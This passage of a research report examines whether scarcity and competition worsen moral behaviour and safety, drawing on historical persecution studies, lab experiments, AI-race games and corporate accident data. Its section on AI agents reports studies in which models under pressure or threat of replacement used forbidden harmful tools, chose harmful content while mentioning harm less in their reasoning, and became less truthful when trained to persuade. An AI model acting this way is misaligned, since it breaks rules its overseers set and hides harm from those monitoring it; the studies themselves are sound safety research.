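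A Jewish community had about a 2% chance of suffering a persecution in an ordinary five-year period. The chance rose to between 3% and 3.5% after five years in which growing seasons were about a third of a degree Celsius colder. If all 936 cities had Jewish communities at the same time, this increase would mean about 30 persecutions in five years instead of 19. The increase is large in relative terms, but more than 96% of communities would have escaped persecution in those five years.

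Anderson and colleagues explain the pattern through the bargain that protected Jews. Rulers let them settle and lend at interest, which the Church forbade Christians to do, and taxed the profits heavily. A ruler who wanted this income for many years had good reason to protect the lenders. But after a bad harvest, the ruler might need money at once and seize their property, or might be unable to hold back a hungry crowd.

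In 1315 the French crown readmitted Jews on condition that they lend money and act as its financial agents. Disastrous harvests followed until 1321. In 1320 a popular movement known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles in the north, then moved south and attacked Jews in Toulouse, Albi and many other towns. The king protected Jews where he could, but the bargain broke down where royal authority was weak, and the massacres took place there.

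This is good evidence that hardship can trigger persecution, but it does not explain why people already hated Jews. Anderson and colleagues stress that medieval antisemitism had many sources, and they do not try to explain it economically. In a city without that hatred, a cold summer might have led to a bread riot instead.

Miguel (2005), in *Poverty and Witch Killing*, studied 67 villages in western Tanzania over 11 years and found twice as many murders of supposed witches in years of drought or flood as in other years. Other murders did not increase. The victims were nearly all elderly women, and their killers were typically their own relatives.

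Miguel's evidence suggests that the loss of income mattered. Extreme rainfall reduced incomes and led to killings, whereas epidemics did neither. If families were simply blaming witches for their suffering, epidemics should also have led to killings, because people in the area believed that witches could cause disease as well as bad weather. Starvation is a less likely explanation, because maize cost only about 11 US cents a kilogram. Miguel suggests that families turned on old women because the women brought in little income and had few allies. Village leaders were almost all men, and women usually left their own relatives behind when they married. According to J-PAL, a research centre on poverty, Miguel also found that more infant girls died after years of bad rainfall.

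Any ordinary moral circle would include a grandmother. Hardship in these villages did more to endanger the people least able to defend themselves than to sharpen the line between "us" and "them." Studies that only compare how people treat insiders and outsiders would miss this kind of harm.

### When shortage was not enough

Economic shocks led to violence only some of the time, even where prejudice was strong. In their 2020 paper *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, Irena Grosfeld, Seyhun Orcan Sakalli and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, in the Pale of Settlement from 1800 to 1927. The Pale was the western part of the Russian Empire, to which the state confined most Jews. Pogroms broke out when an economic shock coincided with political turmoil, mainly in places where Jews dominated moneylending and the grain trade. The link to local Jews' occupations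 suggests that mobs did not simply blame Jews for every misfortune.

Grosfeld and colleagues propose that debt connected crop failure and political upheaval. If a peasant owes 100 roubles and the crop fails in a stable year, the lender will probably wait, because both expect to do business again. During a revolution, neither can count on next year, so the lender demands the money now and the peasant cannot pay. A mob could then destroy the debts along with the lender. So the effect of a shortage on the relationship depended on whether the two sides still expected to deal with each other in the future.

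Modern elections show a similar distinction. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by an average of 30%, so a party with 10% of the vote would typically rise to 13%. Ordinary recessions and severe economic shocks that were not financial had no comparable effect.

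If lost income alone turned voters against minorities, any deep recession should do so. Financial crises may differ because voters blame them on bankers and politicians, and because governments rescue banks while households lose their homes. This explanation would fit the link between trust and moral circles in the university survey, but the election data do not test it directly. A far-right vote is also an imperfect measure of how much someone cares about outsiders, since some people vote that way mainly to punish the government.

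### Growth, security and the New Deal

The best-known general theory of how prosperity affects tolerance comes from the economist Benjamin Friedman's 2005 book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. Friedman argues that people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When living standards rise, most people are doing better than before, so they worry less about whether others are catching up and become more willing to accept immigrants, extend rights and help the poor. When living standards stagnate, people can get that satisfaction only from being ahead of others, which not everyone can be. In this report's terms, stagnation makes people focus more on positional scarcity.

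The theory is about growth, so a rich country that stops growing is in more danger than a poor one that is growing quickly. Growth here means a rise in most people's living standards rather than in total output, so an AI transition that doubled national income without improving life for most households would count as stagnation.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered a different theory in *The Silent Revolution* in 1977. Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis is that people most value whatever is scarce. People who lack food or safety put these first, while people who take them for granted care more about freedom, self-expression and the environment. A second hypothesis is that people largely keep the priorities they formed while growing up. Values should therefore change slowly, as generations that grew up in security replace those that did not, although a crisis can shift values temporarily.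 Christian Welzel, a leading researcher at the World Values Survey, explicitly linked security to the moral circle. Waytz and colleagues quote Welzel's view that "Fading existential pressures open people's minds" and lead to solidarity beyond one's own group.

The surveys offer little support for Inglehart on this last point, since people in richer countries did not have larger moral circles. But most participants in the university survey were in their early twenties, and students in a poor country may well have grown up in comfortable homes.

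The Great Depression is a hard test for both theories. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job. Friedman's theory predicts that Americans would become meaner, but he accepts that this period is the great exception in American history. Under President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, Congress insured bank deposits, protected trade unions, set a minimum wage, and created old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. Violence against minorities did not clearly follow the economy either. In 1940 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears reported that lynchings in the American South had been more common in years when cotton was worth less. Donald Green, Jack Glaser and Andrew Rich showed in 1998 that the relationship disappeared when they extended the data into the Depression.

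Inglehart's hypothesis fits this case better. If people most value what they lack, then voters who had lost their savings and jobs should want insured savings and unemployment pay. Their stronger wish for security led to more generous laws, which suggests that Welzel's step from insecurity to intolerance is not automatic.

But the New Deal mostly expanded protection for people already inside the moral circle. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, and therefore most Black workers. Historians disagree about whether the main reason was racism or administrative convenience. Officials pressured several hundred thousand people of Mexican descent, many of them American citizens, to leave the country. Americans who could imagine needing relief themselves did a great deal for each other but rather little for people beyond the border. In 1939, a bill to admit 20,000 refugee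 children from Germany failed in Congress.

Germany had a similar slump, but the Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. Comparing two countries can't show which of their many differences mattered, and Germany had also lost a war and lived through hyperinflation. But the comparison rules out the claim that depressions of the same size always have the same effect on tolerance.

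### Trust, protection and rivalry

Strong institutions seem to have made the most difference in the historical studies. In medieval and early modern Europe, cold weather harmed Jews most in weak states and in places with poor soil, and the connection faded over time. In an earlier version of the persecution study, summarized on VoxEU, weather no longer had a discernible effect on expulsions after 1600. Anderson and colleagues attribute the change to better connected markets and more capable governments. A town that can buy grain from elsewhere suffers a smaller shortage, and a strong ruler can protect a minority even when everyone is hungry.

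Outlawing persecution is not enough to stop it. Public accusations of witchcraft had been illegal in Tanzania since 1928, but courts convicted only seven of the 1,622 people arrested over witch killings in the 1970s and 1980s. Relatives would not testify, and officials who intervened appeared to side with the witches. A state also protects minorities only if those in power want it to. The Nazi government was far more capable than any medieval king, and it used that capacity to murder minorities.

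The evidence for trust is weaker, since the survey results are only small correlations. But the pogrom study suggests how trust could work, since lenders and debtors tolerated each other through bad harvests as long as they expected to deal with each other again. The same expectation could explain why Thai and Guatemalan farmers did not turn against other villages in the lean season. If so, confidence that the relationship will continue is what matters, and governments and companies can partly build it by trading, meeting regularly and keeping small promises.

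It also matters whether people see outsiders as rivals for whatever is scarce. Boonmanunt and Meier cite earlier experiments in which competition for scarce resources increased favouritism, and they suggest that poverty alone did not have this effect because it put nobody in competition. One village's poor harvest did not make the next village richer. In the prosperous years Friedman describes, people can also see a newcomer's gain as harmless to them. Rivalry gives people a reason to see someone else's safety as their own loss, though the case of the Tanzanian grandmothers shows that cruelty can occur without it.

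## Does competition itself make people behave worse?

Poverty did not turn the farmers in Thailand and Guatemala against the next village, but they were not competing with it. AI companies compete with each other, and economists have argued since the eighteenth century about whether competition makes people behave better or worse.

Adam Smith expected markets to civilise people. A shopkeeper who wants customers to return can lose more from a reputation for cheating than he gains from one swindle. Karl Marx and the American economist Thorstein Veblen expected markets to alienate people from one another and encourage dishonesty.

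In a 2004 essay, *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, the economist Andrei Shleifer made the argument closest to the fear about AI. If one factory cuts its costs by employing children, rivals that refuse to must charge more for the same goods, and they lose customers until they copy it or close. Shleifer applied the same reasoning to bribery and misleading accounts. He was more hopeful about the long run, because competition also makes societies wealthier, and people with more money are more willing to pay for ethical conduct.

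Shleifer's factory owners may hate child labour as much as ever, but their incentives have changed, and competition drives out those who refuse to use it. Experiments can test whether competing also changes people's values or state of mind, so that they behave worse even when they gain nothing by it.

### The price of a mouse

Armin Falk and Nora Szech published the best-known experiment in 2013. They had students in Germany choose between taking 10 euros and saving a healthy young mouse that a laboratory would otherwise have killed as surplus. When students decided alone, about 46% took the money. In another version, a seller had the mouse and a buyer had 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed on a price. About 72% of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less, as were about 76% in a larger market with several buyers and sellers.

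Competition was only one of several differences between the two situations. Sellers shared responsibility with a buyer and could watch others trade. They also had several rounds to give in, while people deciding alone chose once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later argued that this repetition, rather than the market, explained the result. Other follow-up studies with different designs reached conflicting conclusions.

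### Forty-five experiments at once

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, examined how much the answer depends on how the experiment is designed. They invited research teams to devise online experiments, each with one group that competed and one that did not. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The researchers picked 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered a working experiment. The researchers then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the 45 experiments, about 400 to each. They had registered all the designs and analyses in advance, so nobody could leave out a disappointing result.

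Three of the designs show how differently the teams understood the question.

| What people competed for | How the team measured moral behaviour | Could bad behaviour help someone win? |
|---|---|---|
| An extra £0.70 for reporting more solved puzzles than a random rival | Falsely reported puzzles | Yes |
| £10 for the best of 25 people at positioning sliders on a screen | Gifts to charity from a separate £0.50 | No |
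| Symbolic medals for rank in a group of four | Paying to raise or lower the other members' money | No |

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse (effect size d = −0.086, 95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). The average person who did not compete behaved better than about 53% of those who did. If competition had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

The designs' results differed by much more than chance would explain. By Huber and colleagues' strict standard, four designs found that competition worsened behaviour and one found that it improved it. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten designs of this kind. A researcher who ran just one of them could expect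 a result anywhere between −0.477 and 0.308. Falk and Szech's mouse experiment was also a single design, so it could not have settled the question, however carefully they ran it.

Even this small average effect may be slightly overstated. In four experiments, people may have dropped out at different rates depending on whether they had to compete, which can distort the comparison. Without those four, the average effect shrinks to −0.066. The half of the designs that the teams rated more highly showed no clear effect, although Huber and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a design's rating and its result.

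If Shleifer is right, competition should do most harm where bad behaviour helps people win. Bad behaviour gave people an advantage in 26 of the 45 designs. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between those designs and the rest, but 45 designs are too few to detect a modest one. The stakes were also tiny. Teams could not pay an average bonus above £1.70, and participants competed with strangers they would never meet. These experiments are therefore better evidence on whether competition itself corrupts people than on what people do when their company's future depends on winning.

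### Losers and winners

Ozan Isler, a member of one of the 45 teams, suggested in The Conversation's *Does competition make us less moral?* (2023) that a tiny average effect could hide a larger effect on some competitors. His team had pairs of people compete in a number-guessing game and then tested each person's honesty separately. Overall, competition had a small negative effect (d = −0.1) that was not statistically significant. When the team analyzed winners and losers separately, it found that losers had become more dishonest (d = −0.34) and winners had not changed.

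Isler describes this finding as exploratory, meaning that the team had not planned the comparison in advance, and says that nobody has replicated it yet. Researchers who split their data in several ways will sometimes find a striking difference by chance. The groups were also small. If the team had the usual 400 participants, it compared about 100 losers with about 200 people who had not competed, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.24. If the guessing game took any skill or effort, the losers may also have differed from the winners before it began.

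Another set of experiments found the opposite. Schurr and Ritov's *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* reports five studies in which winners were later more dishonest than losers in an unrelated task. This happened only when people had won by outperforming others, not when they had won by luck or met a personal goal. Schurr and Ritov suggest that beating other people gives winners a sense of entitlement.

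That result has not held up well either. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, researchers in Leicester and California repeated the dice game with 259 people and did not find that winners cheated more. People with a strong sense of fairness cheated less whether they had won or lost. So one exploratory result links worse behavior to losing, an older set of studies links it to winning, and a larger follow-up links it to neither.

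### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built a game much closer to an AI lab's situation. Two players represented rival companies developing a technology. Each round, they simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Players also earned points each round, and Unsafe always earned more than Safe.

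| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The risk of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, someone who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds would face a 20% risk.

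The researchers set the maximum risk of losing the points at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. At 90%, racing throughout was a very poor strategy. Two players who both chose Unsafe for nine rounds would have 68 points each but only a 10% chance of keeping them, so their expected score was 6.8 each. Two players who always chose Safe would keep 59 each.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They added the 10% version only after seeing early results. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than in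 the other two, so people did respond to danger, but weakly.

All the findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these predictions failed. The clearest finding is that people tended to choose Unsafe right after their rival did. In one model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The link was weaker in another model, which accounted for some pairs playing more unsafely than others throughout. In that model, the link narrowly missed statistical significance for players who had just chosen Safe themselves (p = 0.057).

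The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the raw data, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. But in the simplest model that controlled for both players' previous moves, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. A more complex model let the effect of position depend on those moves. If both players had just chosen Safe, being behind was associated with more Unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant in only one of the model's two versions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). If a player had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, being ahead was associated with more Unsafe choices.

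The effect of being behind is also hard to separate from the effect of having an unsafe rival, since a rival usually gets ahead by choosing Unsafe. And losing players had a selfish reason to choose Unsafe, even if they felt no fear. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could earn 1.4 extra points a round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk.

Two features of the design matter even more for this report's question. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game measured how careful people were for their own sake, rather than their restraint when others could be harmed. People might be more or less careful with strangers' lives than with their own £2.

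### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe made up 17% of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 33% of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%, and the three Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time.

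The models also responded to different things. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its choices depended far more on the danger than people's did. Claude Sonnet 5, like the human players, seemed to respond mainly to its rival's last move. GPT-5.4-nano followed no obvious rule. Competition doesn't have one typical effect on AI systems, at least in this game.

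Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. With no extra instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 19.7% of its decisions when it was leading and 33.1% when it was last, which looks like a response to falling behind. But when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63.2% of the time and players in last place 50.2%. Pham and colleagues point out that players take the lead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders may have been the players already taking more risks. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

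The description of the executive affected choices far more than position in the race did. Changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk did not predict their choices. If AI agents at work respond this strongly to instructions, a manager's impatient instructions could do more to make them careless than the state of the race.

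These results are exploratory, and it is unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it answered 97.4% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but a series of sensible-looking moves doesn't prove that they do.

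### AI agents under pressure at work

AI agents now do much of the labs' work, including writing code and running experiments. Staff pass deadlines and targets on to these agents, so competition could lead the agents to cut corners even if the staff remain as careful as before.

The largest test of this is *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), which gave models 5,874 simulated tasks involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI systems that copy themselves. In each task, an agent could use a safe tool or a harmful one, and the instructions clearly forbade the harmful one and explained what damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error that the agent could not fix, even when the agent used it correctly.

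The agent then received up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure, with each task using one of six kinds. In the time version, the deadline shrank from more than six months away to less than an hour away. In the financial version, the company lost revenue and market share until it was close to collapse. In the resource version, the agent ended up with less than 1% of its processing power and one remaining use of its tools. In the other three, the messages threatened to replace the agent, offered it more authority, or hinted that nobody was watching.

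By the end, the models had used the harmful tool in 46.9% of tasks on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used it in 79.0%. Before the messages began, most models rarely used it, including OpenAI's o3, which did so in about 2.2% of tasks. All six kinds of pressure increased harmful choices, though different models were sensitive to different kinds. When Sehwag and colleagues asked them directly, the models called the harmful tools unsafe more than 99% of the time, so they were not acting out of ignorance.

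The comparison between 2.2% and 46.9% exaggerates the effect of pressure, because a model had one level of the task in which to lapse before the messages began and 13 by the end. A single lapse at any level counted as a lapse for the whole task. A model with a constant 5% chance of lapsing at each level, regardless of the messages, would have lapsed in 49% of tasks by the end. Sehwag and colleagues do report that many lapses came soon after the first message, which suggests that the messages had some effect. The study could have measured that effect by including a control group of agents that met the same repeated errors without pressure.

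The choice was also starker than most real ones, because these agents had to break a rule or fail, whereas a safety test at a lab usually works but takes too long. The name of a tool may matter as much as many kinds of pressure. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings, OpenAI's o4-mini used them in 59.3% of tasks, up from 15.8%.

*MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents chose content to post, under either normal conditions or a threat to their survival. Agents under threat chose the most harmful content more often, although it was always the worse choice on average and lost them points. Perceived scarcity could therefore lead agents to do harm that doesn't even help the company. Agents under threat also mentioned the harm less, which is worrying for anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning. Models judged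 81 of 92 memes harmful outside the market, but under pressure in the market they acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes.

In a smaller case study, *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an agent managing a company's financial records worked properly under normal conditions but resorted to risky behaviour when it faced dismissal if the company kept losing money. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) proposes separating the part of the system exposed to the pressure from the part that carries out actions. An organisation can do something similar by letting someone who does not have to meet the sales target decide whether to release a product.

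### Training AI to win

The agents in those tests faced pressure only through their instructions, but competition can also shape a model during training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between two versions of each. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and discarded the losing ones, which is the selection route on a small scale, applied to messages instead of companies.

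Misbehaviour increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. With one training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, a 57% increase but only about five more pitches per thousand. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

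Competition may not have caused the increases. El and Zou did not train a comparison model to please an audience without a rival, and a salesperson without competitors also has a reason to exaggerate. Misrepresentation and success also did not always rise together, since the training method that raised Qwen's misrepresentation by 57% barely improved its sales. The experiment does support a narrower worry, that rewarding a model for persuading people can make it less truthful without anyone intending that. A lab rushing to win customers may use more of this training and check the results less carefully.

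### Does falling behind matter more than competing?

Competition could plausibly make people behave worse. People who are about to lose everything have less reason to be careful than people who are comfortably ahead, because they have little left to protect. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

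The hypothesis that competition itself makes people behave worse is plausible but unproven, because the direct evidence is thin. Isler's result is a single unreplicated comparison, and being behind had no consistent effect on either the people or the language models in the race game.

A better experiment would assign some players in the race game to start two steps behind, some level and some two steps ahead, while others developed the same technology with no rival. A setback would cost a bystander money. If falling behind, rather than competition itself, reduces restraint, players who start behind should impose more risk on the bystander than those who start level, and players who start level should behave much like those with no rival. As far as I know, nobody has run this experiment.

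The idea that people copy a rival's unsafe choice has somewhat better support. It was the strongest pattern in most of the analyses of the race game with human players, and people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in a similar way. If falling behind is the main problem, the labs in second and third place should weaken their safeguards first, and the leader should have the least reason to follow. But if labs mostly match each other, a visible cut by any lab could spread to all of them, including the leader. In that case, other labs might also copy one that visibly kept its safeguards.

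## Do companies cut safety when money is short or rivals press?

A setback in the laboratory races cost a player a couple of pounds. Real companies have far more at stake, and governments have recorded their injuries, crashes and inspections for decades.

### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. Workplaces averaged about 41 injuries a year per 1,000 workers. When a company's debt was higher by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, or about two more per 1,000 workers.

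Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years, so a plant that was always dangerous could not produce this result. If accidents were draining the companies' money, high injury rates should have come before high debt, but they did not. But companies choose how much to borrow, and Cohn and Wardlaw do not treat this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. They therefore looked at three outside shocks that changed some companies' cash and not others'.

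| Shock | Companies it affected | Change in injuries if cash flow changed by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits | Those with foreign profits, which gained cash | 8.7% fewer |
| The 2007–08 financial crisis | Those with a lot of debt falling due, which lost cash | 11.9% more |
| Swings in oil prices | Oil producers, at their sites outside the oil business | 8.4% fewer when cash rose |

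The effects in the last column are larger than any that actually occurred. The tax holiday was worth only about 28% of a standard deviation, so it reduced injuries by roughly 2.4%. Each test also has a weakness. Injuries at the companies the crisis hit hardest were already following a different trend, and the oil test covers only 19 oil producers. The tax result became less certain when Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces within the same industry. But the three shocks hit largely different companies, and it is hard to think of one hidden factor that would explain all three results.

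Safety spending is easy to postpone because it pays off slowly. Suppose a $1 million machine guard would save $1.5 million in lawsuits and lost production over ten years. A company with cash would buy it, but one with a loan due in March may not be able to, even if its managers care just as much about their workers. Breaking the terms of a loan also gives creditors more power to demand cuts, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsens after companies do so.

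An older study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found instead that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that a company can save money in ways that hurt workers without breaking any rule. If they are right, a clean inspection record is poor evidence that a struggling company is still being careful.

### Airline profits and accidents

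*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. A profit margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, because a crash can reduce profits in the year it happens. Bad management might also cause both losses and accidents. But the link between low profits and accidents became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, so permanent differences in management can't explain it.

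The link seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, with no clear link at the six largest, but the accident data were too sparse to confirm the difference. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, may watch them more closely.

A later study of 133 US airlines suggests that being close to a profit goal may endanger safety more than falling far short of it. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that accidents were most likely when an airline was near its profit goal, and least likely when its results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. A manager just short of a target can reach it by trimming maintenance, whereas one far below it gains little by trimming. Rose assumed that more profit always pushed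 risk in the same direction, so the model could not have shown a peak in accidents near the goal.

### When business is too good

Safety can also get worse when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines using swings in world metal prices, which are outside a mine's control. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially. But shocks that gave a mine more cash without making its metal more valuable reduced injuries.

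Suppose a safety check stops production for a day and costs a mine $100,000 in lost sales. If the price of metal doubles, the mine can more easily afford the check, but the check now costs $200,000. In these mines, the higher cost of stopping mattered more than the greater ability to pay. A frontier lab whose revenue is multiplying is probably more like a mine in a boom than an airline near bankruptcy, so its managers may feel that they can't spare the time for safety work, even though they could easily pay for it.

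### Garages that pass polluting cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Most also do repairs, so a loyal customer is valuable. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, the garage passed roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

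Cars in crowded areas might be cleaner, so Bennett and colleagues accounted for each car's make, model, age and mileage. They also looked at garages that have no customers to lose because they test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by the New York police. Pass rates at these garages fell rather than rose with the number of neighbouring garages, which suggests that they differ from other garages in more than their lack of competition.

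A quirk in the rules provides better evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after some driving. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier could pass with two checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so this trick worked better on older cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. That pattern is hard to explain unless mechanics were cheating.

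New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They were also struggling to survive, since 40% closed within a year. A shortage of customers and competition from rivals may do more harm together than either does alone.

The effect in New York is small, possibly because most garages there already had plenty of competition. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides when a new competitor may enter a local market. They followed the same cars and garages before and after a rival arrived. The rival's arrival raised pass rates at existing garages by nearly 10 percentage points. On the emissions part of the test, the rate rose from about 90% to 95%, so garages rejected half as many cars. The effect was largest where a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little.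 If AI is similar, a merger that left three leading labs instead of five would not restore much caution.

Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before the new rival opened, so expecting competition was enough to change behaviour. Local air pollution then rose by about 20%. Garages also became more lenient about brakes and other safety problems, but road accidents did not noticeably increase. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers with bad brakes learn about the problem and either fix it or drive more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to fix an exhaust that mainly harms other people.

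Carmakers may respond to competition in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions tests.

### Scientists who expect to be beaten

Several garages can compete for customers and survive on the same street, but scientists who want credit for a discovery compete to be first, which is closer to positional scarcity. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They measured quality objectively, using a public database that records how well each published structure fits the experimental data.

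They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. Scientists working on highly promising proteins were 60% more likely to be in a race than those working on unpromising ones, finished more than two months sooner, and produced structures that were 0.7 standard deviations worse.

To check whether promising proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to map as many proteins as possible and cared less about publishing first. These groups also did somewhat worse on promising proteins, but they spent slightly more time on them than on others. Subtracting their decline in quality leaves about 0.4 standard deviations, which is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the harm from competition.

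They also ran a randomised survey of 309 structural biologists. Those told to imagine that a rival was very probably working on the same project said they expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of them. This drop may be small relative to the time saved because some scientists were reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, or believed that they could do the same work faster.

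Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams whose rivals published first in such races were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Structural biologists expected losing to hurt them more than it did, so they were driven partly by perceived scarcity.

Other scientists later improved many of the rushed structures and recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

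### Airlines and reactors after deregulation

In 1978 the US government began letting airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. Many people expected the new competition to make flying more dangerous. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, McKenzie quotes the lawyer Paul Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that it had already had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety."

The accident figures did not support these fears. In Rose's data, accident rates fell by about 7% a year between 1957 and 1986, and risk did not increase after deregulation. This is compatible with Rose's finding about profits, because a one-standard-deviation drop in an airline's profit margin would cancel only about one year of that progress. Better aircraft and navigation could easily hide some harm from financial strain. The national trend therefore shows that competition did not cause a large rise in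 accidents, but it may still have had a smaller effect on safety.

Nuclear power is a stronger counterexample because it offers a comparison group. From 1999, utilities whose prices were set by state regulators sold about half of US commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compares these reactors, before and after the sales, with reactors that had not changed hands. State electricity policy largely determined which reactors were sold, so owners were probably not just getting rid of the most dangerous ones. Safety, measured by fires, unplanned shutdowns, serious violations and workers' exposure to radiation, held steady or improved, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

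The new owners had a strong financial reason to prevent breakdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in sales each day it is idle. Under the old system, a utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers. Many of the faults that endanger the public also stop a reactor from running, so good maintenance improved both safety and profits.

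Something similar is true of airlines, since a crash destroys an expensive aircraft and scares away passengers. Rose notes that insurers, employees and passengers all have reasons to punish a careless airline, although they know less about its safety than the airline does. Deregulation also left the safety regulators in place. The FAA could still ground an airline, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its own inspectors at every nuclear plant.

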